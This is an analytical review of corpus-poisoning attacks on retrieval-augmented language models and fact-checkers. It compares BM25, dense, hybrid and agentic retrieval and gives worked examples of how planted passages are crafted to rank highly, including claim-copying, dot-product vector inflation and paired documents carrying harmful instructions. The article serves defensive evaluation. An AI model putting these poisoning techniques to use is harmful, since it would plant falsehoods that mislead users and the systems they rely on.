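# How Sparse, Dense and Agentic Retrieval Pipelines Withstand Planted Evidence

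## How planted evidence passes through a retrieval pipeline

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true. Most systems search a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or the abstracts of scientific papers, for a few passages that bear on the claim, and base a verdict on those. Question-answering systems built on large language models work in much the same way, using what is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This design is vulnerable because anyone who can edit a wiki page or publish an article that the system indexes can add deliberately false text to the collection. Documents containing such text are *planted evidence* ("poison" in many papers), and the claim or question whose answer the attacker wants to change is the *target claim*.

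Sparse retrieval compares words, dense retrieval compares learned vectors, and in agentic retrieval a language model searches, reads the results and searches again. To compare how well these systems withstand planted text, we need to know how often it reaches the component that makes the decision and how often it then changes that decision. These rates should be measured separately because a design can do well on one and badly on the other.

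### One false claim, from collection to verdict

FEVER, a benchmark of 185,445 claims that software must check against Wikipedia, includes the claim that Starrcade was an annual professional wrestling event that began in 1988. The claim is false because the 1988 show was the sixth annual Starrcade, which puts the first in 1983. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) gave claims like this one as headlines to GROVER, a language model that writes news-style text, and added the resulting articles to the collection that the software searches. The Starrcade article describes a monthly event "for the decades between 1988 and 2003". This contradicts the claim that the event was annual, but it supplies the false starting year that the attacker needs.

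The collection now holds both versions. A first search has to cut millions of passages down to a handful, so it must be cheap. The systems that Du and colleagues tested on FEVER look up pages by the names that occur in the claim; many others rank the whole collection, and the standard sparse method for that is BM25. For a query $Q$ with words $q_1,\dots,q_m$ and a document $D$, the score is

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

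where $f(q_i,D)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length in words, and avgdl is the average length in the collection. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is a weight for rarity: $\log\left(1+\frac{N-n_i+0.5}{n_i+0.5}\right)$ for a word that occurs in $n_i$ of $N$ documents. Suppose that "Starrcade" occurs in 50 of 5.4 million documents and "event" in 500,000. Their weights are then about 11.6 and 2.4, and a match on the name is worth nearly five matches on the common word.

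The fraction adjusts for repetition and length. Common settings are $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, which *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020) used when matching lines on till receipts to web pages with BM25. With these settings, in a document of average length, one occurrence of a word counts 1.0 times its IDF, two count 1.38, five count 1.77, and no amount of repetition gets past 2.2, a ceiling set by $k_1$. The parameter $b$ controls the length correction, so in a document a tenth as long as the average, a single occurrence already counts 1.58. An attacker therefore gains much more by writing a short text that contains every word of the claim once than by writing "Starrcade" forty times.

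Dense retrieval handles cases where the words differ. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose answer sits in a passage about the "villain" Sauron. Their system uses two neural networks, one for questions and one for passages, and each turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers. The similarity of question $q$ and passage $p$ is the dot product of the vectors,

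$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p),$$

that is, multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. A passage's vector doesn't depend on the question, so the system can compute all of them in advance (21 million, for a Wikipedia cut into passages of 100 words). Some systems use cosine similarity, which first scales every vector to the same length. The choice has a bearing on security: Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found the plain dot product easier to exploit in question answering, probably because an attacker can then work on the vector's length as well as its direction.

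In Karpukhin and colleagues' tests on clean collections, their dense retriever put a passage with the answer in the top twenty for 78.4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against the dense retriever's 63.2%. The researchers suspect this is because SQuAD's annotators wrote each question with the passage in front of them and so reused its words. An attacker who writes a passage with the target claim in front of them produces the same kind of overlap by reusing the claim's words.

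Sparse, dense and hybrid retrieval (which merges a sparse and a dense ranking) all keep only the top few results, so a small difference in rank can decide whether a document is kept. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), a study of planted texts that carry instructions to the language model, compared BM25 with dense retrieval and found conditions where the attack document's average rank changed only slightly, but enough to cross the top-five boundary.

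In many systems, a *reranker* reorders the results of the first search before the text is read for its content. It scores each candidate, of which there may be a thousand, using a slower model that processes the query and passage together, as in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019). The system then passes on the highest-scoring passages.

The remaining passages go to the *reader*, and there are two main kinds. A *claim classifier* is a model trained on claims paired with evidence, and it outputs one of three labels: supported, refuted, or not enough information. A fact-checker with this kind of reader is called a retrieve-then-classify verifier, and the attacker in the Starrcade case wants it to output "supported". A *language model reader* receives the claim or question and the retrieved passages in one prompt and writes its answer as free text. What it learned in training may conflict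 with the passages, and it can decline to answer.

In agentic retrieval, the language model reads the first results and then either gives its verdict or writes a new query, which goes back to the first search. The new query might ask about the first Starrcade show, for example, rather than the claim itself. (Some agents also split the claim into separate questions before they begin.) It is hard to predict whether this helps the attacker. More searches give planted text more chances to appear. If each search had an independent 30% chance of returning planted text, three searches would return it at least once 66% of the time. Independence is doubtful, though, since a false passage from the first search can shape the next query. The attacker also wrote the planted text to fit the claim's original wording, which the new queries may not resemble. Zhang and colleagues tested a conversational system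 that rewrites each question using the whole dialogue. They found that attacks were less effective there and attributed this to the rewriting.

### Three kinds of planted text

Fluent false articles, such as GROVER's, read like ordinary news or encyclopedia entries and argue for the wrong answer in original wording. Query-copying text contains the target claim or question itself. For example, the planted passages in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) open with a sentence that joins the question to the false answer. Text optimised against a particular retriever comes from an algorithm that changes words step by step to raise the text's score with that retriever. Examples include *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which targets the dense retriever Contriever, and the gradient-guided attacks in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026).

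Du and colleagues found that GROVER had copied the claim into its article for about 20% of claims, and the verifiers got those claims wrong more often than the rest. Copying alone can be enough to get a document retrieved. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents per query, each containing only the query. With a pretrained dense retriever, at least one of the five entered the top ten for every query in both test sets, the scientific claims of SciFact and the medical queries of NFCorpus. Such a document contains no false answer, so it could rank first in every search without changing the verdict.

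### Exposure, success given exposure, and attack success rate

*Exposure* is the share of target claims for which planted evidence reaches the reader. Sung and colleagues define it for a single query as 1 if the top ten results contain at least one document planted for that query and 0 otherwise, and then take the average; Pereira and colleagues call the same quantity Poison@k, for the top $k$. *Success given exposure* is the share of exposed target claims on which the system gives the attacker's answer. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of all target claims on which it does so. Write $E$ for exposure and $S$ for success given exposure, and let $B$ be the share of unexposed claims on which the system gives the attacker's answer anyway, through its own error. Then

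$$\text{ASR}=E\cdot S+(1-E)\cdot B.$$

When $B$ is small, the attack success rate is roughly exposure times success given exposure. Two hypothetical systems, with 100 target claims each, show how these factors can diverge.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed claims | 90 | 50 |
| Attacker's answer, among exposed claims | 27 (30%) | 35 (70%) |
| Attack success rate, if $B=0$ | 27% | 35% |

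System A's search stage lets planted text through almost every time, yet attacks on it succeed less often than attacks on System B. B has the better search but the worse reader, so its owners should probably replace the reader first. The attack success rates alone don't show this, and a comparison of the search stages alone would make A look like the weaker system. If B also got 2 of its 50 unexposed claims wrong in the attacker's favour, its attack success rate would rise by 2 points to 37%, even though the attack didn't cause those errors.

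Du and colleagues compared GROVER's articles with ordinary news articles from MediaCloud, an archive of online news. The MediaCloud articles shared keywords with the FEVER claims but weren't written to mislead a fact-checker. The document search returned MediaCloud articles for 99% of claims and GROVER articles for 87%, yet the MediaCloud articles lowered two verifiers' accuracy by only about 3 points, while GROVER's lowered it by more than 40. The verifiers read only individual sentences selected from the returned documents, and at that step the figures were 17% for MediaCloud and 65% for GROVER. Since exposure is what reaches the verifier, the MediaCloud articles had less of it. They probably also had less success given exposure, because they lowered accuracy less even on claims where every selected sentence came from the added documents.

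Accuracy is also a different measure from attack success. A system that moves from "refuted" to "not enough information" loses accuracy without giving the attacker's answer. Pereira and colleagues count a language model's refusals to answer separately from its correct answers and the attacker's answers, and a fact-checker needs the same three-way count.

### Why published rates cannot be ranked against each other

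An attack success rate of 60% in one paper and 20% in another does not show that the first system is weaker. One reason is that the attackers may have had different *poisoning budgets*. Some papers state the budget as a count per claim and others as a share of the collection, and converting between them requires the size of the collection and the number of claims targeted. In Sung and colleagues' collection, five planted documents for a single SciFact query make up 0.10% of the total, while five for each of the 300 queries make up 22.45%. Du and colleagues used GROVER to write ten articles per claim. This added 995,829 planted documents to 5.4 million clean ones in FEVER and 21,963 to 5,183 in SciFact, where planted documents outnumbered clean ones by about four to one.

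When a collection contains planted documents for many queries, measured exposure depends on whether a study counts only those planted for the query being searched or those planted for any query. Sung and colleagues added planted documents for every query to NFCorpus and searched it with latent semantic analysis, an older vector method. The top ten results contained a document planted for the query being searched for 80.5% of queries, and a document planted for any query for 96.6%.

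The number of passages the reader gets and the share the attacker wrote probably matter more. *GuardRAG* (2026), a defence for question answering, uses the common set-up from an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, in which the system retrieves five passages, and tests against five planted texts per question. If all five get through, the reader has no honest passage to compare them with and can only rely on its training or refuse to answer. If one planted passage is retrieved among ten, up to nine others may contradict it. Both cases count as full exposure, so the exposure rate doesn't show how much honest evidence the reader still has. When Sung and colleagues tested hybrid retrieval on SciFact with ten documents retrieved, one planted document per query was enough for 100% exposure, but 64.7% of queries still had a truly relevant document in the top ten, compared with 66.3% before the attack. With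 five planted documents, exposure stayed at 100%, but the share of queries with relevant evidence fell to 54.7%. They didn't test a reader, so it is unknown how many verdicts would have changed.

Zhang and colleagues ran a single attack, the version of PoisonedRAG that needs no access to the retriever, against Natural Questions and two copies with progressively more texts containing the correct answer. With the system reading five passages each time, the attack success rate fell from 0.62 on the original to 0.11 and then 0.03 on the enlarged copies, partly because correct texts displaced planted ones in the search results. Pereira and colleagues found that reading five passages instead of two raised exposure by about 9 percentage points on average. In Zhang and colleagues' enlarged collections, reading more passages also brought in more planted text, but for most attacks it did not produce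 more wrong answers, because it brought in correct texts too.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack they have the retriever's parameters, and in a *black-box* attack they don't, though almost every study of targeted attacks assumes they know the exact question. This assumption favours the attacker when the target is a fact-checker, because users may phrase a rumour in many ways. Sung and colleagues relaxed it in a test on 162 long SciFact queries. Hybrid retrieval was exposed on 39.5% of them when the attacker knew two random words of the query, about a fifth of its usable terms, and on 89.5% when the attacker knew four. Partial knowledge therefore helps attackers a lot, but a rate that assumes they know the full query is still closer to an upper bound than to a forecast.

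Attack success rates also differ in their denominator, which is the easiest difference to overlook. Suppose a system already gives the attacker's answer on 20 of 100 claims, and planted evidence makes it do so on 24 of the other 80. The attack success rate is 44% if all the claims are counted and 30% if those that were wrong from the start are left out. Zhang and colleagues leave them out, and use the same 100 questions for every targeted attack because earlier studies had each picked their own. *GuardRAG* counts every question in the evaluation. *RAGuard* (2026), another defence for question answering, counts only questions that it classes as attackable, between 33 and 190 per condition. Its rate for an undefended dense retriever is 0.101 when planted texts make up 10% of the collection but 0.029 at 20%. The additional planted texts are very unlikely to have made the system safer, and with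 33 questions, a single answer moves the rate by 3 points.

Papers also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *GuardRAG* counts any output that contains the false answer as a string, which would include a sentence that mentions 1988 only to reject it. *SilentRetrieval* reports both this measure and a stricter one, in which a second language model judges whether the output endorses the false answer. Claim classifiers avoid this problem because they output a label.

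## BM25 against dense retrieval: three studies that disagree

Published experiments disagree on whether BM25 or dense retrieval is safer against planted evidence. Pereira and colleagues found that planted passages reached the reader most often under BM25. In *RAGuard*, attacks almost never succeeded under BM25 but sometimes did under dense retrieval. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) built passages that one dense retriever returned for nearly every query and BM25 returned for none. The first two studies used question answering, and the third measured only what the search returned, so none tested a fact-checker's verdicts.

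The studies also planted different kinds of text. Pereira and colleagues' passages open with the question, *RAGuard*'s are rewrites of the correct passage, and Zhong and colleagues' are strings of words chosen to raise a vector score. The studies may therefore disagree because some kinds of planted text rank higher under BM25 and others under dense retrieval.

### How copied and paraphrased text score

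The example is again the false claim that Starrcade was an annual professional wrestling event that began in 1988. One planted passage repeats the claim word for word. Another paraphrases it as "Starrcade, a yearly grappling show, started in 1988." An honest passage reads, "Starrcade, a professional wrestling event, ran annually from 1983." We assume that each sentence is in a passage of average length with no other words from the claim, so each matching word adds exactly its IDF weight to the score.

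Without small words such as "was", the claim has seven words. Plausible weights in a collection of 5.4 million documents are 11.6 for "Starrcade", 5.2 for "wrestling", 3.6 for "1988", 3.3 for "annual", 3.1 for "professional", 2.4 for "event" and 2.2 for "began". The copied passage matches all seven words and scores 31.4. The paraphrase matches only "Starrcade" and "1988" and scores 15.2. The honest passage matches four words and scores 22.3.

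The vectors in this example have three numbers instead of 768. The claim and its copy are both $(2,1,2)$, the paraphrase is $(2,2,1)$ and the honest passage is $(2,-1,2)$. Each vector has length 3, so the cosine similarity is the dot product divided by 9. Similarity to the claim is $(4+2+2)/9=0.89$ for the paraphrase and $(4-1+4)/9=0.78$ for the honest passage.

| Passage | Claim words shared | BM25 score | Cosine similarity |
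|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, copies the claim | 7 | 31.4 | 1.00 |
| Honest | 4 | 22.3 | 0.78 |
| Planted, paraphrases the claim | 2 | 15.2 | 0.89 |

If the reader gets two passages, BM25 returns the copy and the honest passage, while dense retrieval returns the copy and the paraphrase, both of which are planted. The vectors are hypothetical, and a real model might place the honest passage closer to the claim than the paraphrase is. But the copy ranks first under both methods, however the other two score. Copying the claim should therefore help an attacker against either method, and paraphrasing it should hurt the attacker more under BM25.

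### Passages that open with the question

Pereira and colleagues took 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents, and MS MARCO, whose questions draw on passages from the web. Each planted passage opens with the question and a false answer, repeats the question's key terms, and leaves out the correct answer. The researchers tested all 432 combinations of the two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths (two, three or five passages), three database arrangements, two readers and four ways of splitting the documents. The retrievers were BM25, a dense retriever called BGE, and a graph retriever that follows links between related documents.

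The paper summarises its results with a linear regression. Each coefficient is the average change in a rate when one setting changes from its baseline and the others stay the same. The baseline retriever is BM25, so a coefficient of −0.040 for dense retrieval means that exposure was 4 percentage points lower than under BM25. The paper lists only the five largest coefficients for each measure, and a dash below marks an effect outside those five.

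| Change | Exposure | Refusals | Correct answers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 to dense | −0.040 | −0.025 | +0.098 | −0.073 |
| BM25 to graph | −0.170 | +0.078 | +0.065 | −0.143 |
| Two passages to five | +0.092 | −0.054 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b | – | −0.080 | −0.088 | +0.169 |
| Add a second, clean database | – | – | +0.060 | −0.044 |
| Poison that second database too | – | – | −0.066 | +0.062 |

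Dense retrieval lowered attack success by 7.3 points but exposure by only 4. Removing exposure from one question can prevent at most one successful attack, so at least 3.3 points must come from better answers on questions whose exposure did not change. This is plausible because BGE generally ranked the planted passage lower and the reader gave more correct answers. Under graph retrieval, exposure fell by 17 points and attack success by 14.3, but more than half of the prevented attacks became refusals.

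The 4-point difference in exposure is small. All 432 configurations reuse the same 200 questions, so the difference corresponds to about eight questions. The effect also depended heavily on the dataset. In a second regression that allowed settings to interact, the combination of dataset and retriever had the largest influence on attack success, with coefficients averaging 0.155 in absolute value. On HotpotQA, exposure was high for all three retrievers and close to its maximum at five passages. The advantage of dense and graph retrieval appeared mostly on MS MARCO, where the researchers think honest passages competed better.

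Their design also can't show whether BM25 did worse because it is weaker in general or because the planted text was well suited to attacking it. Every planted passage contained all the words of its question, which is close to the best an attacker can do against BM25. A paraphrased passage might have reversed which retriever did worse, as it does in the Starrcade example.

The choice of reader mattered more than the choice between BM25 and BGE. Attack success was 16.9 points higher with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b than with Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The reader has no influence on the search, so this whole difference arose after retrieval. About half of the additional wrong answers replaced refusals and the other half replaced correct answers. (Two models from different companies can't show whether a reader's size was the reason.)

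The second database held another copy of the same dataset. Compared with using a single poisoned database, adding this copy lowered attack success by 4.4 points when the copy was clean and raised it by 1.8 points when the copy was also poisoned.

### Passages rewritten from the correct one

*RAGuard* used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. A language model rewrote correct passages by adding false statements, reversing key facts, or inserting faulty reasoning. An attack succeeded if the rewrite ranked above the correct passage and misled the reader. A question was attackable if a planted passage was among the retrieved candidates. The counts of successful attacks below are the study's rates multiplied by the number of attackable questions.

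| Planted share of the collection | Questions counted | BM25 | Dense | Dense, trained against planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 69 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 139 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 190 | 2 | 10 | 13 |

BM25's rates are 0.000 at the first three levels and 0.011 at 30%. The paper's explanation is that the rewrites changed the meaning but kept most of the original keywords, so they barely affected a ranking based on words. This explanation is incomplete. For example, if the question is when Starrcade began, and the correct passage says 1983 while the rewrite says 1988, both passages share the same words with the question and get the same BM25 score. The planted passage should then come first about half the time.

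The length correction could break some of these ties in favour of the correct passage. With the settings used earlier, a match in a passage 50% longer than average counts for 0.83 times its weight. This would slightly lower the scores of rewrites that added statements, but not of those that only reversed a fact.

A better explanation is that BM25 rarely found relevant text of any kind. In the clean collection, it placed the correct passage in the top five for only 6.8% of questions, compared with 28.2% for the dense retriever. At the 10% level, BM25's figure was 7.0%. If BM25 misses a passage, it would usually also miss a rewrite with the same keywords, and a rewrite it misses can't mislead the reader. Karpukhin and colleagues' 59.1% for BM25 on Natural Questions came from an easier test, which counted the top twenty results instead of the top five, but the gap is large enough to suggest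 that something was unusual about *RAGuard*'s BM25. *RAGuard* warns that the zeros do not show that BM25 is a defence, and that a retriever this weak is not a usable alternative.

A second test on NFCorpus, the medical collection, has the same problem. Over 2,481 queries, attack success was 0.000 for BM25 and 0.008 for the dense retriever, but each retriever placed the correct document in the top five for under 2% of queries in the clean collection.

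*RAGuard* mainly tests two defences. The first trains the dense retriever to rank rewrites below the originals. *RAGuard* concludes that this reduces attack success, but its counts show a reduction only at the 10% level. At the other three levels, the trained retriever did slightly worse. The second defence answers the question again with each passage left out in turn, then removes the passage whose absence changes the answer most or makes the reader more certain. This brought attack success to zero at 10% and 30%, the two levels with completed runs, but it requires six answers for every five passages. Those tests had at most one planted passage per question among the retrieved results. If two planted passages agree, removing either leaves the wrong answer in place, and the paper acknowledges that this defence would then probably fail.

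### Passages optimised against dense retrievers

Zhong and colleagues wanted a few passages that would appear in the results for thousands of questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. They grouped training questions by the similarity of their vectors and produced one passage per group. An algorithm used the retriever's parameters to replace words one at a time, raising the passage's average similarity to the group. The passages are 50 tokens long and mostly unreadable.

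Their success rate is the share of test questions with at least one of these passages in the top twenty, so it measures exposure. The figures below are percentages for Natural Questions, whose collection holds about 2.7 million passages. DPR is the system that Karpukhin and colleagues introduced, and ANCE is another trained dense retriever.

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
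| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever with training on MS MARCO | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, exposure reached at least 50% for all five. The passages also worked in other collections. Fifty passages optimised on Natural Questions and added to the FEVER collection appeared in Contriever's top twenty for 97.9% of claims. But passages built for Contriever reached less than 0.5% exposure on the further-trained version of Contriever, and none on retrievers from a different family.

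Under BM25, the passages built for Contriever had 0% exposure. Zhong and colleagues also ran the optimisation against BM25 itself, and again got 0%. The algorithm produced passages of one repeated word, such as "what" fifty times. This fails because a passage meant for a whole group of questions can only use words that many of them share, and BM25 gives those common words low weights. Repeating one of them can't multiply its weight by more than 2.2. An attacker who knows the exact question can avoid this problem by putting all its rare words in a single sentence. The 0% therefore shows that BM25 resists passages aimed at many questions at once, which is a different threat from a passage written for one claim.

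The passages built for Contriever also exploited the plain dot product, which depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. In the Starrcade example, doubling the paraphrase's vector to $(4,4,2)$ raises its dot product with the claim from 8 to 16, past the exact copy's 9, while its cosine similarity stays at 0.89. Zhong and colleagues found that their passages had unusually long vectors. Capping the length of every passage's vector reduced exposure from 99.4% to 0.6% but also lowered accuracy on the clean collection from 56.7% to 53.4%. They did not optimise new passages against the capped retriever, so an attacker who knew about the cap might do better.

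These passages do not argue for a wrong answer. When the researchers kept a short piece of misinformation at the start of each passage and optimised only the rest, Contriever's exposure fell to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten. They did not test a reader, and a string of unrelated words probably would not persuade one.

Two later studies revised some of these findings. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* and got similar or somewhat lower rates for four of the five retrievers. For Contriever with further training, they measured 48.4% with one passage, where the original paper gives 0.5%. They suspect a typing error, but one wrong digit would not explain why their rates for 10 and 50 passages are also much higher (84.0% and 96.0%). They cut the time to produce a passage from four hours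 to 15 minutes, so attacks with many passages are more realistic than in 2023. They also found the attack weaker against more recent retrievers and confirmed that it transfers poorly from one retriever to another.

In the other study, *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked retrievers without using their parameters. They noticed that shuffling the words of a sentence hardly changes its vector similarity, while deleting one or two important words changes it a lot. Their algorithm therefore searches for a good set of words, with little regard for order. Against the dense retriever GTR-base, 50 passages reached the top twenty for 5.2% of Natural Questions, compared with 9.6% for the method that uses the parameters. On NFCorpus the rates were 44.3% and 71.2%. An attacker without access to the parameters can therefore still get planted text retrieved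 by some systems, but less often.

### Whether the match explains the disagreement

Text optimised for vectors fails under BM25 and text that copies the question does well, as expected if the match between text and ranking rule decides the outcome. But going by the Starrcade example, copying should also work against dense retrieval, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Sung and colleagues' query-copying text had full exposure under dense retrieval, while its exposure under BM25 was 100% on SciFact and 87.6% on NFCorpus.

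In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how copied wording affects fact-checking. They planted fluent false passages for 100 claims from each of four benchmarks, with and without search queries derived from the claim placed at the start of each passage. They then measured the share of planted passages that reached a reader that takes five passages. Without the queries, the averages for three dense retrievers were between 77% and 84%. Adding the queries raised these averages by 7 to 16 points, and BM25 then also returned nearly all the planted passages. So wording close to the claim helps planted passages get through dense retrieval as well, although fluent text on the right subject already gets through most of the time.

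This would explain why Pereira and colleagues found a difference of only 4 points. Their passages suited BM25 very well and BGE nearly as well. Differences between dense retrievers can be much larger. *Divide and Doubt* (2026), a question-answering study, planted the same passages in collections searched with three dense retrievers, each returning five results. Contriever retrieved 85.9% of the planted passages, ANCE 81.1% and a version of DPR 42.6%. ANCE retrieved these passages almost as often as Contriever, although it was far harder to attack with Zhong and colleagues' optimised strings. The security ranking of dense retrievers can therefore change with the planted text, as can their comparison with BM25.

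*Can It Reach the Generator?*, the study of planted instructions, compared BM25 and dense retrieval on 55 queries. Overall, dense retrieval was somewhat more exposed. Almost all of that difference came from one type of attack text, which entered the top five about 20 percentage points more often under dense retrieval. For most of the other types, the choice of retriever had no significant effect.

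The match explains Zhong and colleagues' result and the small size of Pereira and colleagues' difference. It does not explain the result in *RAGuard*, where the rewrites should have suited BM25 about as well as the originals did, and where poor retrieval is the likelier cause. A direct test would plant copied, paraphrased and optimised passages in one collection and search it with both kinds of retriever. None of the three studies did this, so their average rates don't show which retriever is safer. BM25 does have one advantage that doesn't depend on averages, which is that an attacker has to anticipate the words of the claim, and no single passage can do this for thousands of claims.

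### Reading more passages from a single search

Reading more passages can only raise exposure, because the top five results include the top two, but it may also lower success given exposure.

In Pereira and colleagues' experiment, exposure rose by 9.2 points between two passages and five, and the third passage alone accounted for 4.2 of those points. Refusals fell by 5.4 points at five passages, so the reader gave more answers, some of them correct and some the attacker's. Refusals, correct answers and attack successes add up to 100%, and neither of the last two changed enough to enter the paper's lists of the five largest effects. The published coefficients therefore imply that attack success changed by between −0.6 and +4.4 points, so at most about half of the additional exposure turned into successful attacks. The increases appeared mainly where retrieval was weaker, as with BM25.

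The result is different when the attacker has enough passages to fill the reader's list. Wu and colleagues planted five passages per claim and let the fact-checker read either five or ten. With five, planted text could fill the whole list, and attack success averaged 90% for open-source language models and 84% for commercial ones. With ten, five of them genuine, it fell to 80% and 65%. Nearly all the planted passages were retrieved in both cases, so the longer list mostly added genuine evidence. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in question answering when they added correct texts to the collection.

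Adding clean passages doesn't always weaken an attack, though. *DenialRAG* (2026) placed one planted passage in the reader's list for every question and varied the number of clean passages around it. The planted text is written as a correction of the true answer, so it accounts for the evidence that contradicts it. On Natural Questions, with Mistral-7B as the reader, attack success stayed between 87% and 93% however many clean passages were added. *ToxicRAG* (2026) compared several attacks on question answering and found that their success rates changed in different ways as the number of retrieved documents rose. Reading ten passages instead of five is a reasonable precaution against planted text that only asserts a false answer, but it may do nothing against text that claims to correct the true one.

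## Hybrid retrieval and attacks that must satisfy two rankings

Hybrid retrieval merges a sparse and a dense ranking, which should help against some planted evidence. The strings that Zhong and colleagues built for Contriever ranked near the top under that model, but BM25 never retrieved them, so a merged ranking should push them down. Merging should do little to stop text that copies the claim, because such text ranks high under both methods.

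### Reciprocal rank fusion

The usual merging method is reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) introduced in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*. It ignores the scores that the searches produce and uses only the positions. A document $d$ gets

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

where $r$ runs over the rankings. Three hypothetical passages show the effect.

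| Passage | Dense rank | BM25 rank | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, optimised for dense search | 1 | 400 | 1/61 + 1/460 = 0.0186 |
| Clean | 10 | 10 | 1/70 + 1/70 = 0.0286 |
| Planted, copies the query | 1 | 1 | 1/61 + 1/61 = 0.0328 |

The optimised passage loses to the clean one, and would beat it only if BM25 ranked it 22nd or higher. The copy beats both.

Cormack and colleagues chose 60 after a pilot experiment in which accuracy hardly changed for constants between 20 and 100. The constant matters more for security, because without it the optimised passage would score about 1.0 and the clean one 0.2. Cormack and colleagues wanted the constant to limit the influence of a single system that ranks a document unusually high, and an attack on the dense retriever alone produces such a ranking.

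The protection also depends on how much the results of the two searches overlap. Many systems, such as the one in *Intelligent Scientific Literature Explorer using Machine Learning (ISLE)* (2025), merge only the first 100 or so results of each search, and a document missing from one list gets no score from it. A planted passage that ranks first in one list but is missing from the other scores 0.0164, which is lower than the score of any passage in the top 61 of both. But if the two lists share only six passages, a reader that takes ten has four places left, and the planted passage will probably get one of them.

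The main alternative is a weighted sum of the scores themselves, $\alpha\cdot\text{dense}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{BM25}$, with each first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) found this more accurate than reciprocal rank fusion on clean collections, partly because ranks discard the distances between scores. They didn't test attacks. In the earlier Starrcade example, the copied claim comes first under either method. The honest passage and the planted paraphrase tie under reciprocal rank fusion because each comes second in one ranking and third in the other. With a weighted sum and $\alpha=0.5$, the paraphrase scores higher than the honest passage, 0.25 to 0.22. With $\alpha=0.3$, which gives BM25 more weight, the honest passage scores higher, 0.31 to 0.15.

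### Paired documents against a weighted hybrid

*Semantic Chameleon* tested the weighted sum as a defence. Its main collection was 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a computer security forum. The target queries were requests such as how to bypass authentication, not claims to fact-check, and the attacker wanted the system to answer with harmful instructions.

The attacker planted two documents for each query. The first was mostly legitimate text that linked ordinary wording on the subject to the second, which carried the instructions. An algorithm then changed words in both to move their vectors. The paper counts a retrieval only if both documents reach the top five. To succeed overall, the pair must also be stealthy, appearing for fewer than 30% of ordinary queries.

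| Attack | Search | Trials | Both retrieved | Both retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for vectors | Dense | 50 | 38% | 6% |
| Optimised for vectors | Hybrid, all three weights | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised for both rankings | Hybrid, $\alpha=0.7$ | 25 | 100% | 20% |
| Optimised for both rankings | Hybrid, $\alpha=0.5$ | 25 | 100% | 36% |
| Optimised for both rankings | Hybrid, $\alpha=0.3$ | 25 | 100% | 44% |

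Hybrid search blocked all 50 attacks that ignored BM25, although with only 50 trials, the attack's true success rate could still be a few per cent. *RAGuard* predicted that an attacker facing hybrid search would write documents to rank well in both BM25 and dense search. An attacker who did this got both documents retrieved every time.

*Semantic Chameleon* nevertheless concludes that hybrid search makes attacks much harder, because success was 38% under dense search and only 20–44% for the joint attack, which was optimised for both rankings. But the 38% counts only retrieval, while the 20–44% also requires stealth. When the same measure is used for both, the joint attack on hybrid search did better than the attack on dense search alone, with retrieval of 100% against 38% and overall success of 20–44% against 6%. Some of that gain may come from testing the joint attack on a sample of 2,000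 documents, where the planted text had fewer competitors. The paper recommends an $\alpha$ of 0.5 or less, but the joint attack had its highest overall success at those weights.

Stealth also matters less to someone who plants false evidence. If the attacker wants one false claim marked as true, having the article turn up for other queries does little harm to the attack, except that someone is more likely to notice it. The 100% is therefore the more relevant figure for a fact-checker.

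The result for vector-only attacks did not hold in the paper's second collection, a 2,000-document sample of the Wikipedia articles used in FEVER. Both documents reached the top five in all 25 trials there, under dense and hybrid search alike. The paper counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for more than 90% of ordinary queries. Wikipedia probably has few articles that compete with text about bypassing authentication, so this result is weak evidence about false claims on subjects the collection covers well. But it does show that hybrid search can't lower the rank of planted text when the collection has no better match for the query.

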